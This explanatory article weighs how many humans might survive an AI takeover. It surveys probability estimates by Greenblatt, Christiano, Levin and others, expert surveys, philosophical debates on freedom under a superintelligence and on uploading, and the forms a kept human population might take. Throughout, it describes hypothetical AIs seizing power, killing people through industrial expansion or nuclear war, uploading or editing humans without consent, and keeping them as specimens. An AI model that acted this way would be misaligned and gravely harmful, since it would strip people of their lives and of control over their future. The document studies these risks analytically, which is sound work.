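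Matolcsi published the essay partly to provide evidence to an AI that might one day read it. A promise by someone in 2024 is weak evidence of what a civilisation will do after it has spread across galaxies. The promise also has to reach an AI that takes arguments of this kind seriously. Matolcsi notes that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never act on an argument about simulations. An AI with the same temperament might fully understand the offer and still refuse to give up a planet it could see in exchange for ten it couldn't.

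## What would such a life be like, and would it be a good outcome?

Matolcsi's bargain would reward an AI for letting people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, while a trader in brain scans would reward it for providing a file. An AI that kept people for its own reasons would also have requirements about how many it needed, what they could do and whether they could change. Two equally safe populations might therefore live very different lives.

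### Five kept populations

| How the AI keeps people | Numbers | Freedom | Reproduction | Change over generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | As many as the land supports | Wide, inside the boundary | Up to them | They may flourish, stagnate or die out |
| For study | As many as the research needs | Whatever the research allows | Planned, if the group is small | The AI steers or prevents it |
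| As evidence for outsiders | Enough to convince a visitor | Real if visitors can check, staged if not | An unbroken line of descent | Slow, so that visitors recognise the AI's makers |
| Edited to suit the AI | As many as it likes | People want what the AI has made them want | The AI chooses the traits | Fast, and away from present humans |
| Stored as uploads | Everyone it scanned | None | None | None |

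Being left alone is probably the best of these, but an indifferent AI would not help if the population grew too large or shrank too far. Suppose five million people live in a fenced area and their number grows by 1 per cent a year. After 500 years there would be more than 700 million people on the same land, unless they had fewer children or hunger limited their numbers. If women instead had 1.5 children each on average, close to the present European level, only about 170,000 people would remain after ten generations.

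People in a small population kept for study would have less say over their families. If *N* people in each generation have children, and they pair off at random, the group loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety per generation. A group of 500 would lose 4 per cent in a thousand years, but a group of 50 would lose a third. Zoos limit this loss by choosing which animals breed. In 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius because the European breeding programme already had enough giraffes with similar genes. An AI would have a reason to arrange marriages if it kept only 50 humans, but could let them choose their own partners if it kept five million.

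Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats control over breeding as the mark of domestication. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. People in the fenced area would be much like house cats, while people in a managed group of 50 would be closer to cattle.

If an AI kept people to show to outsiders, how well those people lived would depend on how well the outsiders could check their conditions. Before Red Cross delegates visited the Theresienstadt ghetto in June 1944, the Nazis painted the houses, planted gardens and sent about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. One delegate then wrote a favourable report. If visitors could arrive without warning or search the AI's memory, it would have to provide decent lives instead of staging them.

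An AI could edit people through selective breeding or genetic changes instead of surgery. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, letting only the tamest reproduce. By the tenth generation, nearly a fifth of the cubs whined for human attention and licked their keepers like puppies. Ten human generations would take about 250 years, but an AI that rewrote genes directly could finish in one generation. Edited people might feel freer than anyone alive today, because the AI would have given them only desires they could act on.

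### The Culture

The standard favourable picture of life under superintelligence comes from Iain M. Banks's fiction about a civilisation called the Culture, published from 1987 to 2012. Its AIs, called Minds, run the starships and the enormous artificial habitats where most people live. Nobody needs money or a job. People live for three or four centuries, change sex at will and produce drugs in their own glands. They can leave, and when the Culture goes to war, some of its citizens secede in protest.

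Still, the Culture's humans have no way to hold a Mind to account. They rely on the Minds' good character and on the Minds to restrain each other. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel species into a war without consulting the human population. Another Mind reads people's thoughts without permission, and the other Minds punish it only by shunning it and giving it an obscene nickname. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine working for the Culture's intelligence service blackmails the hero into a mission.

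An AI could provide such a life without giving up much. Eight billion people with a thousand times the energy humanity uses now would need less than one part in 10 billion of the Sun's output. But the Culture's Minds enjoy human company and want people to do well by their own standards, while an AI that kept humans as specimens would have no reason to be so generous. The Culture is therefore a better guide to what aligned superintelligence might offer than to life after an AI takeover, although some readers think even its citizens are pets.

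### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would agree with those readers. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he starts from Minsky's remark about pets and argues that making AI kind would not solve the problem. He uses republicanism, a theory of freedom that owes its modern form to the philosopher Philip Pettit and is unrelated to the American party. The argument has five steps.

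1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A party dominates people if it could interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis, even if it never does.
3. Power is arbitrary unless the people under it can make it respect their interests as they themselves see them.
4. Nobody could make a superintelligence do that.
5. A superintelligence would therefore dominate people however kind it was, and they would not be free.

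Many people would reject the first two steps because they think of freedom as the absence of obstacles, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On that view, a horse is free as long as its rider leaves the reins loose and lets it wander. Pettit denies this, since the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that being left alone is neither enough for republican freedom nor required for it. A slave whose master never gives an order is not free, but a citizen who has to obey a fair law may be.

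Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. He objects that power has to be "hostage to reason". This means that a government must listen to its citizens' arguments, and that citizens who aren't convinced by its answers must be able to check its power, as a last resort by overthrowing it. An AI might be excellent at listening, but it wouldn't meet the second condition because nobody could overthrow it.

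He also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, and they would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. This part of the argument is about what life would feel like, so it's weaker if the AI hides or if people trust it completely. For example, the protector god's subjects would pass the eyeball test because they wouldn't know it existed.

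### Is a kind master so bad?

People already live under powers they can't check. No single person can stop a nuclear-armed government from launching its missiles, and the citizens of a well-armed dictatorship may be unable to stop their government even if they act together. Republican theorists answer that these people are unfree, and that the remedy is to reform the institutions that dominate them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why that remedy might not work on a superintelligence. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and sometimes do, which is part of the reason the bank can be independent. If an AI dominates people simply because it is so much more capable, there is no institution to reform, and a legal right to overrule it is little use to people who couldn't enforce it.

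The comparison with existing governments shows that domination is already common, but this doesn't mean that more of it would be harmless. The comparison does suggest that some people would lose more than others, and someone who lives under a brutal dictator might gain a great deal from a change of ruler.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. We would also have to hope that no wise and kindly aliens had the technology to interfere with us. Luck finds these implications suspect and suggests that people shouldn't want as much freedom as possible. In one of his examples, humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could act against humanity's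 wishes would prevent this and make the future better. Luck also points out that parents dominate their children, and that a world where they couldn't would be worse for the children.

A committed republican could accept the conclusion about God, as some atheists do. But Luck is right that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters. His defence covers only an AI that gives people as much freedom as it can and interferes only when it is right to do so, which rules out an AI that kept a few thousand people for research. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet those conditions.

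Welfare might matter more than freedom. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people want to be the family pet and be looked after all the time. A parent whose child was dying of leukaemia might gladly accept a master who could cure the child. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. The disagreement is then about how much freedom is worth, which republican theory doesn't settle.

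An AI might also rewrite its own code so that it would never want to harm people, as Matolcsi's simulators would require. Sparrow accepts that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be at the AI's mercy if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. To be free, they would need an AI that couldn't act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with fixed desires would be an agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent.

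Sparrow also mentions a more practical drawback of fixed motives, which is that the AI might make a mistaken idea of people's interests permanent. The people it kept would also have to take its word that it had changed its code, since they couldn't check. Dividing power among several AIs that watched each other, as the Minds do, might protect people better than one AI's promise, but people would still not hold the power.

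### Is uploading death?

It isn't clear that the archive of scanned brains contains anyone who could be free or unfree. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

To test whether an upload would be conscious, Chalmers imagines tiny machines that replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each does exactly what the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished upload isn't conscious, then either consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while the person sincerely insisted that colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he thinks a good enough upload would be conscious. He assumes that a computer can copy what a neuron does. Philosophers who think only living tissue can be conscious would reject his conclusion.

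He gives an argument for each side of the question of whether an upload is the same person as the original. In the argument against, somebody scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs the copy. The Dave with a body still owns his house and is still married to his wife, so the copy seems to be somebody else. Destroying the original brain shouldn't turn the copy into Dave, so an upload that destroys the brain kills him.

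Now suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month. Let Dave*ₙ* be the person after *n* months. If each small replacement leaves him the same person, then

Dave₀ = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀,

and the person with no biological brain left is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in a day, or in a minute, and it's hard to say at what speed it would start to kill him. But then replacing the whole brain at once shouldn't kill him either.

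These arguments can't both be right. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages matter, as they seem to for a ship whose owners replace one plank at a time. An optimist can say that in the first case Dave survives twice. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to upload him. He is much more confident about the gradual method, though an AI that wanted to upload people quickly would have little reason to use it. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) rejects this preference for gradual uploading. It also distinguishes survival from strict identity, because children change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks they die.

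Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a person could survive as an upload only if a mind is an abstract thing, like a novel, rather than a particular object, like one printed copy of it. If minds are abstract, one person could have many instances, as a novel has many copies. If Goldwater is right and an AI scanned a woman and sold copies of her mind to a million aliens, she would either be alive in a million places or have died when the AI scanned her.

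Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation, and more think it would be death. In a 2020 survey, of about a thousand who gave an answer, 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival. An earlier round, in 2009, asked about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact copy from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, and 31 per cent death.

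### Stored copies and consent

Even an optimist should count a copy that never runs as dead. Chalmers compares reviving a frozen brain to waking somebody from a long coma, but a person who never wakes has no further experiences, just like someone who has died. Redwood Research agrees, though Greenblatt expects an AI with any motive to run the copies to do so, because running some of them takes so few resources. That seems right for some copies, but an AI with an archive of eight billion might run only a small fraction and leave the rest in storage. Nobody could tell at the time which of the archived people were dead, because that would depend on whether the AI ran them even a million years later.

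It is just as hard to decide what counts as consent. A commenter on the essay imagines an AI that has made the Earth uninhabitable and offers people a choice between death, a cramped shelter and a simulated world a thousand times more comfortable. Most might choose the simulation, but the AI would have created the circumstances that made them choose it. It might also upload people without asking, on the grounds that it knew what they would decide after a month's thought. Another commenter points out that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo.

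An estimate of how many people would survive an AI takeover depends on the answers to these questions. Suppose one billion people die in the fighting, one billion survive in their bodies, and the AI scans the other six billion without asking, destroying their brains in the process. It runs four billion of the scans and never runs the other two billion. Of the four billion people it runs, three billion would be content with what happened if they thought it over, and one billion would not.

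| Who counts as dead | Number | Share of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose body died | 7 billion | 88% |
| Redwood Research's definition | 4 billion | 50% |
| Everyone without a living body or a running upload | 3 billion | 38% |
| Everyone without a living body or a complete scan | 1 billion | 13% |

Two forecasters could expect these same events and still give figures that differ by a factor of seven. Greenblatt says the definition makes little difference to his estimates, because he thinks an AI with some wish to respect people would probably keep them in their bodies. It matters far more to someone who expects an AI to keep only scans of people, because that future is extinction under one definition and nearly universal survival under another.

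### What different moral views recommend

People who agreed on all the facts about a kept population could still disagree about whether it was a good outcome.

| What matters most | A protected area for a few million | An archive that never runs | AIs with good lives and no humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Good for those inside, terrible for anyone the AI killed | As bad as death | Bad if people die early |
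| Total welfare over the long future | Tiny beside whatever the AI does elsewhere | Worthless | Possibly excellent |
| Survival of the species | A success if the population lasts | A failure unless somebody revives it | A failure |
| Preventing suffering | Acceptable if life is gentle | Harmless once the scanning is over | Depends on how much the AIs suffer |

For someone who cares about people alive now, the medicine an AI provides could matter more than the limits it places on them. The average person has around 40 years left to live. Suppose that a takeover killed nine people in ten at once, and the AI then kept everyone else young and healthy for 1,000 years. The average would rise to 100 years, so the takeover would count as an improvement if we only added up years of life. Almost nobody would accept that, because the people killed didn't agree to die for the survivors. Anyone who cares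 about present people therefore needs some rule against sacrificing some of them for others, and a takeover that killed large numbers would break it.

Someone who wants to maximize total welfare would pay little attention to the protected area. A population of five million, living 80 years each, would add up to about 60 trillion lives over a billion years. One happy life for each of the 10²¹ stars within reach would be sixteen million times as many. On this view, the value of the future depends almost entirely on what the AI builds elsewhere. This is also why many people would call the protected area an existential catastrophe.

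The survival of the species requires much less. A few thousand healthy people might be enough, whether or not they were free. But anyone who values the survival of the species has to say how far the AI could edit people before they stopped being human. If their descendants differed from us as much as lapdogs differ from wolves, the species arguably would not have survived, even though the family line had. Critics also ask why the species should matter apart from the people in it. If it matters enough, it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die because of the delay.

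People who give priority to preventing suffering would consider some outcomes in which an AI keeps humans alive worse than extinction. An AI might make people miserable to study fear, or threaten to hurt them to pressure another party that cared about them. But it could create far more minds for its own work than the number of humans it kept. If fear and stress made those minds more productive, they could suffer far more in total than the humans could. If the AI treated the humans well, that would be no evidence about how it treated the minds it created.

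### Worthy successors

Some people think that the end of human control, or even of humanity, would be no great loss if AIs had valuable lives. One utilitarian writer argues that this could be true even of misaligned AIs. Consciousness has probably evolved more than once, since humans and octopuses both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Most theories of consciousness explain it by how a system processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. An AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy making them, much as people enjoy owning expensive watches, and AIs that learned from human writing may want less peculiar things. Humans are not especially devoted to filling the universe with happy beings either, since most of the animals they breed are for food.

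Christiano has questioned the picture of AIs as humanity's children, which Moravec used. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies people create. A PepsiCo that ran itself might spread across the galaxy pursuing its own equivalent of profit, without anything a human would recognise as a good life. Others suspect that joy, friendship and curiosity are separate from the ability to achieve goals, so a very capable AI could lack all of them.

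No instrument can detect consciousness, as Chalmers notes, so nobody could confirm that the successors felt anything. In the 2020 survey, 39 per cent of the philosophers who answered thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected the idea. Consciousness alone wouldn't make the outcome good, because the successors might be miserable.

This uncertainty is a reason for people to keep control for now. If they later learn that AIs have wonderful lives, they can still hand over the galaxies, but people living in a protected area could not take the galaxies back from AIs that turned out to feel nothing. The utilitarian writer replies that keeping the option to hand over control is valuable only if humans would use it well, and they might use everything for themselves instead. Waiting also means most people alive today would die of old age before the question was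 settled. Both objections have some merit, but neither is a reason to accept whichever successors happen to seize power first.

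## How likely do researchers think it is that humans survive an AI takeover?

Few researchers have estimated the chance that humanity would survive an AI takeover, and their estimates range from almost zero to about 75 per cent. Greenblatt's 2025 essay for Redwood Research gives the most detailed estimate. He thinks a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. That average includes some futures in which nearly everyone dies and others in which nearly everyone lives. He calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he gives a number for each step, so readers can change one and see how the result changes.

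### Greenblatt's estimate

If an AI had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die, probably because the AI's industry would make the Earth uninhabitable. But he thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI with that much power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly about them or because it expects something in return for sparing them from aliens or people in other worlds.

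He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be impatient or in a race with other AIs, or it might never get round to helping. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with the rest of their work, although he thinks an AI running a vast industrial project might do better. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

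0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for humans, which would usually outweigh impatience or competition. This lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent and raises the result to 72 per cent. He also adjusts slightly for the possibility that some AIs may not want to expand quickly, and ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

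He adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | At most 8% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% |

If these causes are independent, the probability that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 75 per cent. In the futures without extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25 per cent from extinction, bringing his estimate of expected deaths to about half of all people.

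The number of deaths in the takeover itself is especially uncertain. Greenblatt thinks it could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. He takes some reassurance from human coups, which typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders usually want a population to rule over, while an AI with enough robots would not need one. One commenter saw a real chance that an AI's easiest or fastest way to take over would be to start a nuclear war, because it would hurt people more than AIs. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, because he sees no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more people than the explosions.

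### His later revision

In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, from 25 to perhaps 35 per cent. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. If the second estimate covers only industrial expansion, as his original 15 per cent did, adding the other two causes brings the total to about 32 per cent.

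He also gave separate figures for the two sources of a small motive. He thought it 35 per cent likely that an AI would care enough about humans for their own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them. If the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he thought it 75 per cent likely that trade would provide enough of an incentive.

Suppose that these two sources are independent. If both conditions for trade are sure to hold, the chance of at least one motive is

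1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84,

almost the same as Greenblatt's original 85 per cent. If they hold only half the time, it drops to 59 per cent, and if trade never works, it is 35 per cent. Greenblatt accepts that the two sources are correlated, which lowers the chance of having at least one. His optimism therefore depends heavily on trade with parties nobody has ever observed. Another participant thought even 10 per cent was too high for trade leading to people straightforwardly surviving, since many buyers might prefer copies in storage.

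### Other estimates

Christiano's figures from 2023 are similar to Greenblatt's. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans die because of one, which implies that a takeover would have an even chance of killing most people. He gave another 9 per cent chance that something else, such as a more destructive war, kills most people soon after powerful AI arrives, and a 15 per cent chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way. He warned that his answer to the same question might be 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another.

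Christiano has since become more worried about losing control of AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That risk is about how likely a takeover is, and he might still think people have an even chance of surviving one.

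Two other people gave rough figures in online discussions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35 per cent and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow, which implies about a 9 per cent chance of extinction from a takeover in that period. A commenter on Christiano's figures put the chance of a takeover at 24 per cent and thought that many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of those futures. The commenter assigned 33 per cent to outcomes that didn't fit any of the categories.

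John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to be much deadlier. He thinks people would fight desperately if an AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans, so they would either stop the AI early or provoke it into exterminating them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a moderate share of the passengers.

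| Levin's outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of humanity kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| The AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people | 8% |
| The AI kills less than 1 per cent of people | 63% |

Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but we get the same number, (29 + 4)/37, if the middle cases kill half of humanity on average and the last row contains no takeovers. That would leave out any takeover in which hardly anyone dies. If such takeovers made up 10 of the last row's 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33/47, or 70 per cent. Levin also groups a small human zoo with extinction, so we can't tell from his figures how likely he thinks a zoo is.

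A commenter on the Redwood Research essay accepts much of Greenblatt's reasoning but gives only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would have a slight motive to keep humans alive. This includes 1 per cent for preferences it acquired in training, 1 per cent for acausal trade with humans in other worlds and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens. The commenter thinks that developers who managed to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too.

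The same commenter gives an example of an AI that cares. It counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit and values a star it can use for its own purposes at 1,000 units, so killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. By Ord's figures, the AI would lose that many stars by waiting about 20 minutes, so its concern for people wouldn't be enough to make it wait the month that Greenblatt thinks might be necessary.

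Soares and Yudkowsky are nearly certain that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence using anything like today's methods. In reply to Greenblatt, Soares accepted that, at best, humans might end up as something like zoo animals, and that some people think AIs are likely to sell copies of humans to aliens. He doubted that such sales were more than 50 per cent likely, and expected most versions of this to involve something that most people would call death.

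Public warnings often leave out how likely the speaker thinks a takeover is. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), for example, reports only an estimate of the chance of extinction. Someone who agreed with Greenblatt about the consequences of a takeover, and expected extinction only from that cause, would have to think a takeover more than 40 per cent likely to give that estimate. Someone who thought a takeover would certainly kill everyone could give the same estimate while thinking a takeover only slightly more than 10 per cent likely.

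| Who | Estimate | What it assumes | What counts as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people dead on average | An AI takeover | Includes unwanted uploading and drastic changes to the mind; extinction must happen within 300 years |
| Greenblatt, later | 35% chance that most people die | An AI takeover; counts only deaths from industrial expansion | Includes anything similarly bad |
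| Christiano | 50% chance that most people die | An AI takeover | More than half of humanity killed; he does not mention uploads |
| Levin | 89% of people dead on average | An AI takeover, apparently one that kills at least 1% of people | Being killed; he groups a tiny surviving population with extinction |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's essay | 85 to 90% chance that the AI has no motive to keep people | An AI takeover | No separate estimate of deaths |
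| Soares and Yudkowsky | Almost 100% chance that everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | Soares thinks most people would count the steps leading to a sale of copies as death |
| Researcher quoted by CBS News | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Nothing about a takeover | Everyone killed |

### Changing one number

Most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and the commenter who gives slight care 10 to 15 per cent comes from the first step. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with the middle of the commenter's range gives

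0.125 × 0.80 = 0.10.

The chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to 10 per cent, while everything else stays the same.

The next table changes one of Greenblatt's numbers at a time and treats the three causes of death as independent. It keeps his estimate that, when industrial expansion kills a large share of people, everyone dies in three cases out of five and about 70 per cent of people die in the others. The first row differs slightly from his totals because he rounded them.

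| Change to Greenblatt's estimate | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 52% |
| Nobody dies in the takeover itself | 18% | 36% |
| The AI never wants to harm people | 19% | 48% |
| The takeover itself is twice as deadly | 27% | 68% |
| A small motive is 12.5% likely instead of 85% | 58% | 86% |

The last change has by far the largest effect on the chance of extinction. It also brings the average share of people killed close to Levin's 89 per cent, which Levin reached by a different argument. The deadliness of the takeover considerably affects how many people die, but has much less effect on whether anyone survives.

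Greenblatt's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails could matter almost as much. The commenter who used the example of peaches and apples thought the opposite, that small motives normally achieve nothing. If they failed 80 per cent of the time, the result would be 0.85 × 0.20, or 17 per cent. But this is largely the same disagreement, because Greenblatt doesn't count a preference that faint as a small motive. Both disputes are about whether an AI would give something up to keep people alive.

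### What AI researchers expect

The large surveys of AI researchers have no question on whether humans would survive a takeover, but they cover outcomes between very good and very bad. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,704 researchers estimated the long-run effect on humanity of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Long-run effect | Mean answer | Median answer |
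|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, researchers gave 68 per cent to the three middle outcomes. The neutral share has been fairly stable, with a median of 15 per cent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and 16 per cent in a 2019 survey described in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

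But "neutral" describes how good the outcome is for humanity, not who is in control. A researcher might choose it because AI changes little, or because its benefits and harms cancel out. Two researchers who both expected the protected area described earlier might also rate it differently, one as neutral and the other as extremely bad. So the 21 per cent can't be read as the chance that an AI takes over but keeps humans alive.

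AI Impacts also asked for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean answer was 16 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes in the other question. Grace and colleagues think the answers are close enough to suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or disempowerment. Some respondents might expect a permanent loss of control but not think it would be extremely bad, or the gap might come from the wording.

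Only 15 per cent of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and their views may have changed since 2023. That year, 35 per cent of those asked said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so this is only a hint that researchers have become more worried.

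People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even if that happened. People who think the danger is small are less likely to work in the field, so the survey probably overstates how worried experts in general are.

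### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A few weeks later, for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these answers.

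| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures estimate the chance of mass deaths from AI, not the chance of an AI takeover. They could include a war between countries using AI weapons, but would exclude a takeover in which an AI moved everyone to a protected area without killing anybody. They also don't cover whether the other 90 per cent of humanity would survive.

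The forecasting site Metaculus lets users divide their probability among five futures in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). By mid-2025, 230 people had answered.

| Future | What happens | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI progress stalls | 11.8% |
| Futurama | Civilisation continues in recognisable form, and AI mostly helps | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | Civilisation continues in recognisable form, but AI makes life worse | 24.7% |
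| Singularia | AI transforms the world into something like a utopia | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI destroys humanity | 16.5% |

None of the five futures describes humans surviving under an AI that took power against their wishes. Someone who expected a human zoo would have to choose between dystopia, even though civilisation might no longer be recognisable, and the paperclip future, even though people would still be alive. The people who devised the list said they were concentrating on extreme cases, not trying to cover everything.

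### Estimates from historical precedents

In an earlier attempt, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff avoided questions about an AI's motives by looking at what had happened in groups of roughly comparable cases, known as reference classes. He used these as a starting point for estimating the effects of superhuman AI, which people could then adjust in light of other arguments. The figures below are his weighted averages over 50 years.

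| Reference class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% of other species | 6% of their resources |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% chance | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% of resources |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% chance | 13.7% chance of transforming society |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% chance | 30.5% of the economy, if trends continue |

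No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the extinction figure for inventions depends on a statistical assumption. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, if *n* threatening inventions have not caused extinction, the next one has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of doing so. That chance is 4.5 per cent after ten such inventions and 0.5 per cent after a hundred, so the result also depends on which inventions we count as threatening.

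His average estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03 and 4 per cent, depending on how he combined the classes. His average for AI control over the resources now available to humans was between 16 and 26 per cent. He considered this gap a distinctive result of the exercise. It might seem to suggest that humans are much more likely to lose control to AI than to die out.

But the second range is an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover. By his estimate, governments and companies control a fifth of resources, and people still have a good deal of influence over them. An AI that had taken over would control nearly everything, so we can't divide the first range by the second to find the chance of extinction after a takeover.

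The arrival of a more intelligent species is probably the closest precedent for an AI takeover, and Freitas-Groff notes that people who rely on this precedent should be more worried about AI. The cases include the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their habitats, and the highest extinction figure for this group of cases is 67 per cent.

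## Why is it so hard to put probabilities on these scenarios?

Two people who agree about everything AI can do today may still give very different odds of surviving it. Koçak and colleagues found that the optimists and pessimists in their podcast sample rarely disagreed about current facts. They compare Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. No measurement available today settles either question, so people have to rely on judgement, and psychologists have found several ways such judgement goes wrong.

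### Vivid details

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it. When they asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller.

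Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although the invasion was an extra condition. The table gives this result and two similar ones; the flood estimates came from students.

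| Event in 1983 | Average estimate | Added cause | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
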